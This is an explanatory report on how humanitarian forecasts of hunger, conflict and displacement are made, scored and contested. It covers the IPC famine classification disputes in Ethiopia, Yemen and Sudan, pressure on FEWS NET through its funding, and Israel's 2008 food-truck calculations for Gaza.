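# Forecasts of famine, conflict and displacement: who acts on them, and how AI forecasting should be governed

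## What humanitarian forecasts are and why accuracy does not make them safe

Humanitarian forecasts are estimates of how many people a crisis will affect, where and when. Aid agencies, governments and researchers make them so that help can arrive before the worst of the crisis. Most concern hunger, deaths in armed conflict, or displacement, which means people fleeing their homes, either within their own country or across a border. These events depend largely on the decisions of governments and armed groups, who can also read the forecasts.

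What a reader can do with a forecast depends on its resolution and lead time as well as its accuracy. Resolution is how finely the forecast divides places, periods and groups of people. Lead time is the time between its publication and the event it concerns. A figure for a whole country over the next two years may help a donor set a budget, but it is too coarse for choosing a food convoy's route.

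### Hunger, conflict deaths and displacement

Food forecasts still rest largely on human judgement. FEWS NET, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network, describes in *How We Make Projections* the eight steps its analysts repeat every four months. They classify current hunger in an area, write down assumptions about the next eight months, and work out how those would affect poor households' income and food. They then grade the most likely outcome on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the international scale for hunger, and list events that could change the scenario. FEWS NET (2026) projected seven months ahead that 115 to 125 million people would need urgent food assistance in December 2026, about 12% of the population of the countries it covers.

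Forecasts of conflict deaths come mostly from statistical models. Researchers fit these models to databases of past violence, such as the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which records the place, date and participants of individual incidents. They then use the models to estimate how many people will die in fighting in a country, or a smaller area, over the coming months.

Models of displacement use the same databases. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022), in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, describe a model they built for the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) in Somalia. UNHCR wanted monthly forecasts of how many displaced people would arrive in each of the country's 18 regions, one to three months ahead, which it considered enough time to prepare a response. The model combined UNHCR's own counts of arrivals with ACLED's records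 of incidents, market prices, rainfall, river levels and driving distances between regions. The counts had large gaps, partly because fieldworkers cannot safely enter some areas of fighting. Sanaag had the most missing data, with no count for 53% of months.

The Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation, forecasts displacement at a much coarser resolution. Its Foresight model produces national totals, as the Migration Data Portal's *Foresight* notes. The model uses 148 indicators from 18 open data sources to forecast one to three years ahead, according to the council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026). The report forecasts 4.2 million more displaced people by the end of 2027. Its data stop at the end of 2025, so the figure leaves out people fleeing the current war in the Middle East, as Myanmar Now's *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million worldwide by 2027* reported.

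### Anticipatory action

Aid agencies use forecasts to take anticipatory action, which UNDRR (2025), the UN's office for disaster risk reduction, defines as acting ahead of a predicted hazard to prevent or reduce its effects on lives, livelihoods and humanitarian needs. Under an anticipatory action framework, agencies and governments agree beforehand on a trigger (a forecast threshold), a list of actions and a source of money, so that nobody has to negotiate once the forecast arrives. CERF (2025), the UN's emergency fund, had committed $124.7 million to 25 such frameworks by mid-November 2025.

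Hurricane Melissa set off one of these triggers in Haiti in October 2025. The government and its partners, including the World Food Programme, sent warnings to 3.5 million people and cash to nearly 50,000, according to allAfrica's *COP30*. But a trigger can also be reached too late for some early actions. When Typhoon Man-yi approached the Philippines in November 2024, the forecast crossed the first threshold, which told agencies to get ready, but crossed the second too late for actions that needed 72 hours. Agencies then moved $7 million from early action into ordinary emergency relief, according to the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA's anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response*.

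Agencies activated anticipatory action frameworks 146 times in 2025 and reached 9.6 million people, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). Most frameworks cover floods, droughts and tropical storms. Pressure to extend them to wars is growing because needs are high and funding is falling. ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory action in fragile and conflict-affected settings* (2025) estimates that nearly 240 million people need aid, most of them in fragile or conflict-affected places, and projects a fall in humanitarian funding of up to 45% between 2023 and the end of 2025. Wars pose a different problem because an army, unlike a cyclone, can change its plans if it learns where aid agencies expect people to gather.

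### How forecasters score accuracy

For events that either happen or do not, a common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that fighting will reach a certain town within a month, and it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. A colleague who gave 0.5 scores 0.25. If the town had stayed quiet, the first forecaster would have scored 0.64 and the colleague 0.25. A single event proves little, so evaluators average the score over many events.

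Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. If the real probability of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect an average score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If *q* is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an average of 0.16, stating 1 gives 0.20, and stating 0.5 gives 0.25. The score depends only on the stated probability and the outcome, so it does not account for who reads the forecast or what they do next.

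Forecasts of quantities need other measures. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz used the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. For months held out from training, it was mostly between 6,000 and 7,000 arrivals, in data where the average was 3,255. At three months ahead, none of the machine-learning models beat a plain average of all earlier months. Those results are now several years old, but the modellers' choice to keep raw counts is still relevant. Raw counts give the most weight to errors in large flows. The modellers kept them because field staff said that accuracy mattered most in the regions with the most arrivals, and a border force would probably have said the same.

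Humanitarian forecasts are also hard to score because people act on them. Food that arrives in time may prevent the hunger an analyst projected, and the projection then looks wrong.

### Harm from error and harm from use

Writing on the ethics of forecasting often focuses on error. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) gives a typical example, in which an agency spends heavily on flood forecasts and mounts a major response to a predicted flood, but the prediction is wrong. The agency loses money, and forecasters in general lose some of the public's trust. The ethics statement in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that give probabilities on request, likewise concerns overconfident and poorly calibrated forecasts. Greater accuracy does remedy this kind of harm.

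Accuracy does not protect people when someone uses a forecast against them. Protective use of a forecast means acting on it to help or shield the people it concerns. Coercive use means acting on it to stop, expel, starve, attack or otherwise control them. If the forecast, or the data behind it, originally served another purpose, the new use is also repurposing.

Suppose people fleeing a town will reach one of two border crossings. A relief planner has one convoy to send, and a border commander has one company of soldiers with orders to turn the people back. If the best available forecast gives each crossing a probability of 0.5, both will choose the wrong one half the time. If a better model gives well-founded probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, both will be right four times in five, so the improvement helps the commander as much as the planner. Lead time may even favour the commander. If the convoy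 needs six weeks to load and the soldiers need two days to move, a forecast that arrives a week ahead helps only the commander.

The example is invented, but institutions do build displacement forecasts for several purposes at once. *Migration forecasting* (Angenendt and Koch, 2024) lists three: increasing a country's capacity to receive refugees, adapting border security, and planning humanitarian aid. At the time, the EU's border agency, Frontex, was developing models of irregular border crossings, and the EU's asylum agency models of asylum claims. UNHCR, the Danish Refugee Council and Save the Children were forecasting displacement for aid.

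Border security and coercive use overlap but are not the same, since extra staff at a crossing can either register asylum seekers faster or turn them away. Angenendt and Koch fear that forecasts could alarm the public and lead to closed crossings or racist attacks on particular nationalities. They point out that models built on group data still carry these risks, because a group can be harmed without anyone identifying an individual. They name no closure or attack that a forecast caused, so this counts as feared misuse. A forecast also hardly needs to be accurate when officials want its figures to justify decisions they have already made, which Angenendt and Koch observe is often the case.

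### What forecasters say about harm

For *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) spent 40 to 65 minutes interviewing each of 21 forecasting experts about the harm forecasts can do. They started from a Microsoft list of technology harms with four headings: injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, and erosion of social and democratic structures. The first author coded the transcripts by hand. Separately, the team had a language model, Claude 2.1, sort the same transcripts, then checked its categories and quotations and merged the two analyses.

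Much of the resulting list concerns error, such as hurricanes that turned, aid that missed the poorest, and warehouses of unsold stock. A few interviewees also described harm that accurate forecasts could do. A professor of computer science who maps displacement to guide aid said that "other war parties" might use the maps differently. A technologist in government said a published forecast of protests could prompt the authorities to "crack down really fast", which could help cause the instability it predicted. That forecast would still count as a success by the Brier score. The head of a software company said "The better the forecast, the worse the harm", imagining criminals who use forecasts to plan their activities.

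Rostami-Tabar and colleagues arrange all this in a grid, by whether the forecast is accurate and whether the harm is intended. Their hypothetical example of intended harm from an accurate forecast is a hostile force that uses a displacement forecast made for aid workers to attack the places where families will gather. The example fits the grid poorly, because they introduce the grid as being about the forecaster's intentions, and here the attacker intends the harm while the forecaster may mean well.

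The study offers little evidence of how much of this has happened. The closest it comes is the professor's remark that others had arguably used individual-level movement data, collected with good intentions, for different purposes. In the body of the paper, the professor says that there are "documented cases" of persecution or abduction because of the data. In the fuller quotation in the appendix, that sentence begins with "Maybe", and neither version names a case. The interviews are good evidence of what some forecasters worry about, but poor evidence of how often it happens. The team chose the 21 interviewees for their expertise, and they came largely from business, software, retail and public health. Only one gave the humanitarian sector as their field, and the team did not set out to interview the people whom forecasts of hunger or flight concern.

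The study ends with ten proposals, most of which would make forecasts more accurate or easier to understand. These include simpler models, plain statements of uncertainty, audits for bias, feedback from users, and "model cards" that set out a model's data and assumptions. They would do little to stop someone who understands a forecast perfectly and wants to use it to do harm. Two proposals do address how forecasts are used. One is to work through, before publishing a forecast, what could go wrong, which an interviewee recommended especially for conflict areas. The other is to control who can see forecasts, which one interviewee said "shouldn't just be consumed by anyone for any reason".

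### Access control, aggregation and purpose limitation

Access control is a rule or technical barrier that limits who may see or query a forecast, such as a password that an agency issues after checking the applicant. The German Federal Foreign Office and IOM's *Workshop Report on Forecasting Human Mobility in Contexts of Crises*, which records a meeting of 67 specialists in Berlin in October 2019, favours sharing data within the humanitarian community and with "vetted counterparts". Deciding who belongs in that group is hard. The meeting included people from Germany's ministries of defence and the interior as well as from UNHCR and the World Food Programme.

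Aggregation means publishing totals for larger areas, longer periods or broader groups in place of fine detail. UNHCR's Somali records were so sensitive that the modellers had to aggregate them before moving them to a shared server. The specialists in Berlin worried less about misuse when there was less detail, but they saw that aid workers could also do less with the result. In the example of the two crossings, a single national total would leave both the commander and the planner without figures for each crossing.

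Purpose limitation, a legal or contractual rule that people may use information only for stated ends, is the safeguard aimed most directly at repurposing. The Berlin report recommends collecting data for a given purpose with clear objectives, and notes that aid organisations tend to collect data continuously without always having a plan for analysing it. A purpose rule does not make the forecast any harder to read, so its effect depends on whether anyone can detect a breach and has the power to act on it.

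## Famine classification in Ethiopia, Yemen and Sudan

Access controls and purpose rules apply to existing forecasts. In Ethiopia, Yemen and Sudan, the authorities intervened earlier, while analysts were still gathering data or deciding whether to publish. All three disputes concerned the IPC, the hunger scale that FEWS NET and most large aid agencies use.

The IPC began in Somalia in 2004. Relief groups there had too little food for everyone and no consistent way to tell who was closest to starving. A man angry about his clan's share had fired at aid workers. Nicholas Haan, an American working on the UN relief effort, proposed that foreign experts and Somali leaders review the same evidence and agree on a classification. By 2024, the IPC had 60 paid staff and an annual budget of $8.5 million, according to *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It's failing* (Masri, Nelson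 and colleagues, 2024). The IPC says its analyses help direct $6 billion of aid a year.

### From household surveys to a Famine classification

The IPC relies on data collected by others, mainly World Food Programme surveys of what households eat and standardised surveys of child malnutrition and deaths. In each country, a technical working group, usually headed by the national government, compares the figures with a reference table and sorts the population into five phases. An area is classified in the worst phase that at least 20% of its people have reached or passed. If 10% of people are in Phase 5, 15% in Phase 4 and 30% in Phase 3, the area is in Phase 4, because 25% of its people are in Phase 4 or 5.

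The descriptions in the table come from IPC (2024) and the malnutrition rates for the first four phases from USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022).

| Phase | Situation of households | Acute malnutrition in the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Can meet food and other essential needs | Below 5% |
| 2. Stressed | Have just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials | 5–10% |
| 3. Crisis | Go short of food, or avoid it by giving up essential assets | 10–15% |
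| 4. Emergency | Have large food gaps, or avoid them only by emergency measures | 15–30% |
| 5. Catastrophe or Famine | Have an extreme lack of food and face starvation | 30% or more for Famine |

Phase 5 is called Catastrophe when it describes a household and Famine when it describes an area. An area is in Famine when at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. Thousands of people in a district can therefore be in Catastrophe while the district is not in Famine.

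Analysts classify Famine "with solid evidence" when they have clear evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths. They can classify it "with reasonable evidence" when they have clear evidence for two of the three thresholds and judge from the rest of the evidence that the area has probably crossed the third.

Working groups also project phases some months ahead, using the scenario they think most likely. Separately, they may report a "risk of Famine", meaning an area could realistically reach Famine if events go worse than expected. They do not estimate how many people face that risk.

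The Famine Review Committee, a panel of five independent experts, reviews possible Famine classifications. A review starts when a working group finds Famine, when its members cannot agree, when the IPC's global staff are concerned, or when a partner organisation asks for one. The committee examines the evidence, decides whether Famine is plausible and publishes its report. FEWS NET also waits for this review before it declares the highest phase. Governments or UN leaders usually make the formal declaration of famine, after the IPC has completed its analysis.

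Delay at any of these steps can lead to deaths. IPC analysts repeatedly warned of famine in Somalia before July 2011, but large amounts of aid arrived only after they classified it. Masri and colleagues cite a study that estimated 258,000 deaths, almost half of them before the declaration.

### Ethiopia, 2021

In June 2021, during the Ethiopian government's war with forces in its Tigray region, the IPC found more than 350,000 people there in Catastrophe. It did not classify any area as in Famine. The government disputed the method and the conclusions. The IPC published the report anyway, noting that the government had not endorsed it.

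A senior Ethiopian official later told Masri and colleagues that the government had seen this as "unilateral and unauthorized". The government expelled seven senior UN officials and blocked further IPC access. By December 2024 the IPC had done no new analysis in Ethiopia, although the official said talks on repairing relations had begun.

Ethiopia then depended more heavily on FEWS NET, which went offline for several months in 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Alex de Waal, a famine specialist at Tufts University, worried that the effects of that gap would show in Ethiopia. Ethiopia's rulers have hidden famine before. Maxwell and Hailey recount in *Analysing Famine* how the regime of 1984–85 hid a famine during celebrations of the tenth anniversary of Haile Selassie's overthrow, which an earlier famine had helped to trigger.

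### Yemen, 2017 to 2023

In northern Yemen, the armed Houthi movement controlled much of the survey process for years. *A Data Case Study*, from the Sana'a Center, a think tank that specialises in Yemen, describes how Houthi officials vetted questionnaires, interfered in the choice of survey teams and barred raw data from leaving the country. In 2019 they blocked all data collection for the IPC in their areas. In 2020 they approved a malnutrition survey, then refused to give the analysts its results.

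In 2023 the pressure was instead for a more severe classification. According to World Food Programme sources who spoke to Masri and colleagues, the Houthis' aid authority handpicked people to survey access to food, then pressed the IPC to classify many urban areas as food emergencies. A member of the working group said that people there had food and working markets, and that Houthi officers had threatened members who might refuse the classification. A global IPC team reviewed the data and concluded that they overstated hunger. The IPC published neither the Houthi-led analysis nor, for security reasons, its own evaluation.

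The Houthi authority denied threatening anyone and said the World Food Programme had chosen half of the data collectors. The allegation relies on anonymous sources, and the reporters could not determine exactly how the surveyors worked. But the Sana'a Center's account of earlier years describes the same kinds of control, which makes the allegation easier to believe.

Senior UN officials also claimed more than the evidence supported. In late 2017 the UN's relief chief, Mark Lowcock, began warning of the largest famine for many decades, although the available data did not meet the thresholds for famine. The following year some food specialists wanted to declare famine from food-consumption data alone. Nutrition experts and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) disagreed, and the final analysis found no famine. The Sana'a Center concludes that no evidence has ever supported a famine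 declaration in Yemen. That is a fair criticism of the UN's claims, but the Center also reports that there were no reliable current data on deaths, so it cannot rule out that some areas crossed the thresholds undetected.

### Sudan, 2024

Sudan's army-backed government has been at war with a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. In January 2024 MSF measured the upper arms of 659 randomly selected children in Zamzam, a camp in North Darfur for about 500,000 displaced people. Almost 25% were acutely malnourished. The IPC's famine threshold is 15% for arm measurements and 30% when surveyors compare weight with height. MSF also found very high death rates. It screened many more children in March and April, and about one in three were malnourished.

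The government rejected the survey. The head of North Darfur's health ministry told Reuters that aid organisations exaggerated hunger to raise money for "nice houses, cars, salaries". Sudan's ambassador to the UN objected to a famine "dictated from above". A famine finding would have increased pressure to open a border crossing with Chad for aid, and the ambassador feared that arms would reach the RSF the same way. When the agriculture minister raised similar objections, the IPC's manager, Jose Lopez, replied that they went beyond the purpose of a famine review.

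The IPC announced Famine in Zamzam in August, six months after MSF published its findings. Masri and colleagues attribute part of the delay to government obstruction, though fighting, roadblocks and a telecommunications blackout also made data harder to collect.

The IPC's next report was due on 24 December. On 23 December the agriculture minister wrote to the IPC suspending Sudan's participation, as Abdelaziz, McNeill and colleagues (2024) revealed in *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report*. The IPC published on schedule and found Famine in five areas: Zamzam, two other camps in North Darfur, and the resident and displaced populations of the western Nuba Mountains.

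### Controlling the data and the right to publish

Authorities in these episodes could influence classifications without altering the IPC's thresholds or method. An authority that wants to prevent a Famine classification can withhold the data that the method needs. Solid evidence requires information on food, malnutrition and deaths, so blocking a survey of deaths rules it out. Blocking a second kind of survey rules out reasonable evidence too. An authority that wants more aid can choose the surveyors or coach the answers. If the result is still unwelcome, an authority can use its seat in the working group to delay publication, or threaten the people who would publish.

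Maxwell and Hailey documented these practices in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, where their project team interviewed 339 officials and aid workers. In South Sudan, the authorities prevented the collection of data on deaths, and entire analyses were never published. In Nigeria, some people insisted on collecting data on deaths too quickly for the data to be reliable. Analysts also censored themselves to protect their funding, their safety or their future access to the field.

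Some of this shows in the published figures. In several dozen South Sudanese cases, the share of people in each phase rose up to Phase 4, then fell to zero in Phase 5. Nearly half the Yemeni districts that analysts examined for famine risk in 2018 had the same pattern. Maxwell and Hailey think this pattern is very unlikely to be real, because aid would have had to reach only the hungriest people. The result suited everyone involved in the classification, because Phase 4 was severe enough to keep money coming in and avoided the word "famine". But Maxwell and Hailey had no independent measure of hunger, so they could not say how many people belonged in Phase 5.

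The IPC's strict standards of evidence can make suppression easier. They are much better at preventing false announcements of famine than at preventing missed famines. Restricting access to the results would not help, and might make suppression harder to notice. According to Abdelaziz and colleagues, the IPC removed its own Myanmar assessment from its website because it feared for its researchers' safety.

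### The governments' objections

Some of Sudan's complaints were reasonable in principle. In a letter sent before the report was published, the minister objected that it lacked up-to-date malnutrition data and did not assess the summer's crops, which the minister called successful. The minister also questioned whether the IPC could collect data in areas under RSF control. After publication, the government called the analysis speculative and complained of missing field data, according to JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN*.

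Fighting disrupted surveys on both sides of the front, so the government was not responsible for all the gaps in the data, but it had rejected the best survey of Zamzam. A good national harvest does not show that people in a camp cut off by fighting can get food. Missing data would justify leaving an area unclassified, but the IPC classified Famine only where it had data it considered reliable.

The charge that aid groups exaggerate also has some basis. Maxwell and Hailey found that people often inflate estimates of need when money depends on them. But MSF is a poor example, because in 2018 it argued against declaring a famine in Yemen, even though a declaration would probably have brought in more money.

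Sudan also complained that the IPC had not consulted a government team before publishing, but the government had headed the IPC's working group in Sudan and had put its case to Lopez in writing months earlier. The complaint is stronger against a rule that the IPC announced in November 2024. According to Masri and colleagues, the rule requires the IPC's own experts to take over an analysis within two weeks of signs of famine if the situation is exceptional, for instance because the government is obstructing or stalling the work. This reduces the government's role, but the IPC can still consult a government without letting it stop publication.

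The sovereignty objection is harder to dismiss. Almost everyone Maxwell and Hailey studied agreed that governments should lead these systems, and some saw anything less as close to colonialism. Government leadership can also make local people more willing to accept hard decisions about aid, which was Haan's original aim. But it is a problem when the government is fighting in the war that is causing the hunger. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former US aid official who now heads Refugees International, told Masri and colleagues that the arrangement gives a veto to "any belligerent party that does not want a famine declared". Sudan's fear of arms smuggling may justify inspecting trucks at the border, but it has no bearing on how many children in Zamzam are malnourished.

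### Sudan since the withdrawal

In November 2025 the IPC reported Famine with reasonable evidence in El Fasher, North Darfur, and Kadugli, South Kordofan. The RSF had captured El Fasher on 26 October after months of siege. IPC's *Sudan* (2025) estimated that conditions in the besieged town of Dilling were similar to those in Kadugli, but there were too few data to classify it. FEWS NET's *Sudan Food Security Outlook* (2025) judged that Famine might be under way in Dilling too.

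Twenty-five experts carried out the next full analysis remotely in March and April 2026. IPC's *Sudan* (2026) reported no area in Famine, 14 areas at risk of it, and about 135,000 people in Catastrophe. El Fasher and Kadugli had improved largely because starving people had moved elsewhere. In Um Baru, North Darfur, surveyors had found 52.9% of young children acutely malnourished, far above the famine threshold, but insecurity left other evidence scarce. The analysts could make projections for only 56 of Sudan's 195 areas, and for 24 of those they had to infer conditions from similar places nearby.

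The projections assumed average or above-average rain and a good harvest. By October, drought covered more than half of Sudan, and the rains had come too late for most cereals, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Surveyors in two displacement camps in South Darfur found malnutrition rates of 38% and 30.8%, both above the famine threshold. The Famine Review Committee saw conditions worsening rapidly but had too little survey data for a full analysis. Sudan's withdrawal had not stopped the IPC from reporting, but poor access still limited what it could conclude.

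### FEWS NET and its funder

FEWS NET depends on US government funding, which exposes it to another kind of political pressure. In 2024 it issued a famine alert for Gaza and retracted it after criticism from a US ambassador, according to NPR's *The U.S. shut down its famine warning system. What's the impact?* (2025). The Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid suspended the network for six months in early 2025.

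FEWS NET has resumed publishing, but with well-documented gaps. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reported in August that FEWS NET had published nothing on hunger in Gaza since the autumn of 2025. That month it also left Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan, where the United States had already cut aid, out of a regular outlook on food needs. Konyndyk suspected that officials did not want FEWS NET to document the damage from those cuts, but this is an inference. The State Department said that coverage varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and promised to resume reporting on the three countries in September.

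Losing these reports matters because aid agencies act on them. In 2024 US officials used FEWS NET's data to choose where to drop food in Sudan's Nuba Mountains. The IPC can fill some of the gaps. In November 2026 it updated its projection for displaced people around Baidoa, Somalia, and found that their risk of Famine was receding (IPC, *Somalia*, 2026).

### Satellites and machine learning

Satellites can photograph cemeteries even where a government blocks survey teams. Reuters used satellite images to count new graves in seven of Zamzam's graveyards, and found at least 1.6 a day in March 2024 and at least 4 a day by November. The Famine Review Committee cited this work as part of the evidence for its August finding. Masri and colleagues reported that by the end of 2024 the IPC was working with Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab on similar methods and exploring machine learning.

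The grave counts are better evidence of a trend than of the number of deaths. In a camp of 500,000 people, the famine threshold is 100 deaths a day, and Zamzam would have looked far below it on the images alone. Reuters acknowledged that it had probably missed burials, especially of small children, and MSF had estimated in February that a child was dying every two hours, or 12 a day. The counts could be more useful under the rule on reasonable evidence. If surveyors had already established malnutrition and a lack of food, a rapid rise in graves could help analysts judge whether mortality had crossed the famine threshold for deaths.

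Machine-learning models learn from past surveys how hunger varies with conditions such as prices, rainfall and fighting, then estimate it where nobody has done a survey. But if the training data include IPC classifications in which analysts avoided Phase 5, a model will also predict Phase 5 too rarely. The model could reproduce the effects of political pressure even if no official ever saw it.

Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that 5 of 195 areas are in Famine. A model that never predicts Famine would be right about 190 areas (97%) but miss all five famines. Evaluators need to report how many famines a model misses and how many it falsely predicts, as well as its average error. They also need to test it in places as isolated as those where agencies would use it, but those places have the fewest surveys to test it against.

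Remote assessments in Yemen may have greatly overstated hunger, even without machine learning. In 2018, analysts using remotely collected data classified some people in 45 districts as being in Catastrophe. In 2019, assessors were able to visit 29 of those districts and found no evidence of Catastrophe in any of them, according to the Sana'a Center. This casts doubt on using remote assessments in place of visits, although it does not prove that all 29 estimates were wrong, because conditions may have improved before the visits.

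Better remote estimates would make it harder for a government to hide hunger, though it could still keep food out. Frequent, accurate estimates for a besieged town would help aid agencies judge how urgently people needed food. They would also create a new risk, because the besieging army could use them to judge how close people were to starving. None of the three episodes documents this coercive use.

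## Israel's food calculations for Gaza

In January 2008, four months after Israel's government decided to limit the goods it let into Gaza, defence ministry officials calculated how much food the people there needed. They presented the results in slides titled "Food Consumption in the Gaza Strip: Red Lines". The officials made their own calculation rather than repurposing a humanitarian forecast, but it is relevant here because they worked much as an aid agency would.

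Gisha, an Israeli organisation that campaigns for freedom of movement, petitioned for the release of the presentation after the newspaper Haaretz reported that it existed, according to Izenberg's *Rights group 'Gisha' questions goods-to-Gaza policy*. A Tel Aviv court ordered the release in March 2011, and the Supreme Court rejected the state's appeal in September 2012. COGAT, the defence ministry body that deals with Palestinian civil affairs, then handed over two versions, dated 1 and 27 January 2008.

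### From calories to truckloads

The deputy defence minister had already approved a quota of 106 truckloads of goods a day, five days a week, of which 77 were basic food. A conveyor belt at the Karni crossing brought in about 12 more truckloads of wheat, bringing basic food to 89 truckloads a day. The officials wanted to check whether this was enough. The 27 January version of COGAT's *Food Consumption in the Gaza Strip* (2012) does this in four steps.

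The first step was to set a daily portion for each age group and sex, from 1,300 calories for children of two or three to 3,000 for boys of 15 to 18. The average was 2,279 calories, in 1,836 grams of food. The World Food Programme's figure for Gaza was 2,100 calories, compared with 1,890 from UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

Next, the officials multiplied the average portion by the population. They counted 1,476,294 people, left out 94,038 children under two, and added 34 tonnes a day for the solid food that toddlers try:

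(1,476,294 − 94,038) × 1.836 kg + 34 tonnes ≈ 2,572 tonnes a day

The slides give 2,571.5 tonnes.

The third step converted tonnes into truckloads. Trucks crossed only five days a week, so the officials multiplied each daily amount by 7/5 to cover all seven days. They then divided it by the weight a truck carries and allowed for packaging. For vegetables, 373.7 tonnes a day became 523 tonnes per working day, or 26 loads of 20 tonnes, and 26.9 loads with packaging.

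Finally, they subtracted the food that Gaza produced itself and added baby formula and salt.

| Food | Tonnes needed per day | Truckloads needed | Local production, in truckloads | Truckloads to bring in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour and wheat | 289.7 | 15.6 | 0 | 15.6 |
| Rice | 96.6 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Vegetables | 373.7 | 26.9 | 21.6 | 5.3 |
| Fruit | 643.2 | 46.4 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Milk | 685.4 | 29.7 | 5.6 | 24.1 |
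| Meat and eggs | 361.6 | 35.4 | 18.2 | 17.2 |
| Legumes, oil and sugar | 121.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Subtotal | 2,571.5 | 165.6 | 68.6 | 97.1 |
| Baby formula and salt | | 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Total | | | | 101.8 |

Apart from rounding, most of these figures add up. One exception is flour, which would need about 12 truckloads instead of 15.6 at the 35 tonnes per truck printed on the slide. The 1 January version lists 27 tonnes per truck, which gives 15.6 once packaging is included.

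The deduction for fruit is a bigger problem, because Gaza grew less than 15% of the fruit it needed but the officials credited it with 50%, on the grounds that people could eat vegetables instead. If they had credited it with 15%, the total would have been about 118 truckloads. The officials also expected vegetable production to fall by half within months, partly because farmers lacked supplies. Poultry farming was declining because eggs for breeding were hard to bring in. The restrictions could therefore reduce the local production that the model relied on.

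The model's total of 101.8 truckloads was higher than the existing quota of 89. The officials then "adjusted" the model to "culture and experience". They cut fruit and vegetables from 28.5 truckloads to 18 and dairy products from 21.1 to 12, and raised flour from 15.6 to 22. The new total was 88.8. The slides give no calculation for these changes. A result so close to the quota looks more like a justification of it than an independent check.

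Fewer trucks entered than either figure required. Gisha's *Reader* (2012) reports an average of 90 trucks per scheduled working day between July 2007 and June 2008, compared with the quota of 106. Both numbers include goods other than food. If basic food made up the same share of the 90 trucks as of the quota, it filled about 65 of them. Including the wheat from the conveyor belt raises this to about 77 truckloads, if Gisha did not already count it.

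Gisha nevertheless found no widespread hunger or lasting shortage of basic foods, but it did find higher food prices and a rise in unemployment from 26.4% to 45.4% in a year. One possible reason the shortfall did not cause hunger is that 2,279 calories was not a subsistence minimum, although news reports often described it as one. According to the version of 1 January, the portions reflect average Israeli consumption. The health ministry was still preparing a minimum basket, which it expected to be 20% smaller. The later version kept the same calories for every age group.

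### A minimum for relief or a limit for restriction

An aid agency could have produced the same table. Neuman's *Gaza*, published by a research centre of Médecins Sans Frontières, describes the exercise as calculating the volume of aid needed to prevent malnutrition. A relief planner would treat 101.8 truckloads as the minimum that must arrive, while an official running a blockade could treat it as the maximum to let in.

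The slides begin from a cabinet decision to limit goods, but they also recommend a steady supply and a minimum quantity of meat, and warn of malnutrition among children. In the version of 1 January, the aim is to find "the point of intervention" for preventing malnutrition, and to define "a red line as a warning sign" once the smaller basket is ready.

COGAT's covering letter said that both versions were drafts and that nobody had ever based policy on them. Gisha found this perplexing, because the quotas matched some of the quantities in the slides exactly. The match is weak evidence that the calculation set the quotas, because the figure of 106 truckloads predates it. The denial is also hard to accept in full, because officials made the calculation to test a quota that was in force and concluded that supply should continue at that level. The documents do not show whether anyone kept or changed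 the quota because of the calculation.

The claim that Israel restricted food to put pressure on Hamas, the armed movement that had seized Gaza in 2007, is well supported, although the part this calculation played in the restrictions remains unproven. According to Gisha, statements by politicians and senior security officials at the time indicate that pressure on Hamas was the purpose. The head of COGAT told an Israeli commission of inquiry that rocket fire at the crossings had also reduced the quantities entering Gaza. Gisha did not dispute this, but said that other official documents showed restrictions on food with no direct security purpose.

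### Food-supply figures in 2025

Aid agencies and COGAT made similar calculations in 2025, during the war that began in October 2023. UN Geneva (2025) reported that FAO, the UN's food agency, had calculated that 2,297 tonnes of food a day, or 120 truckloads, would give everyone in Gaza 2,100 calories. A year earlier, Oxfam's *People in northern Gaza forced to survive on 245 calories a day* estimated that providing the same 2,100 calories would take 221 truckloads.

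The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) used a benchmark of 60,000 to 62,000 tonnes of food a month. COGAT calculated that a smaller amount had been enough. *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the food that entered in July at 2,106 calories per person per day. It gives the weight of that food as 47,116 tonnes in one place and 53,671 tonnes in another, both below the committee's benchmark.

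Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what the trucks carried. COGAT's figures imply 2,700 to 3,100 calories per kilogram, depending on which weight is correct, while the committee's benchmark implies about 2,100 to 2,200. The 2008 basket had only about 1,240, because two-thirds of its weight was fruit, vegetables and milk. Supplying that basket to 2.1 million people would take about 110,000 tonnes a month before deducting local production. By July 2025, only 1.5% of Gaza's cropland was both undamaged and accessible.

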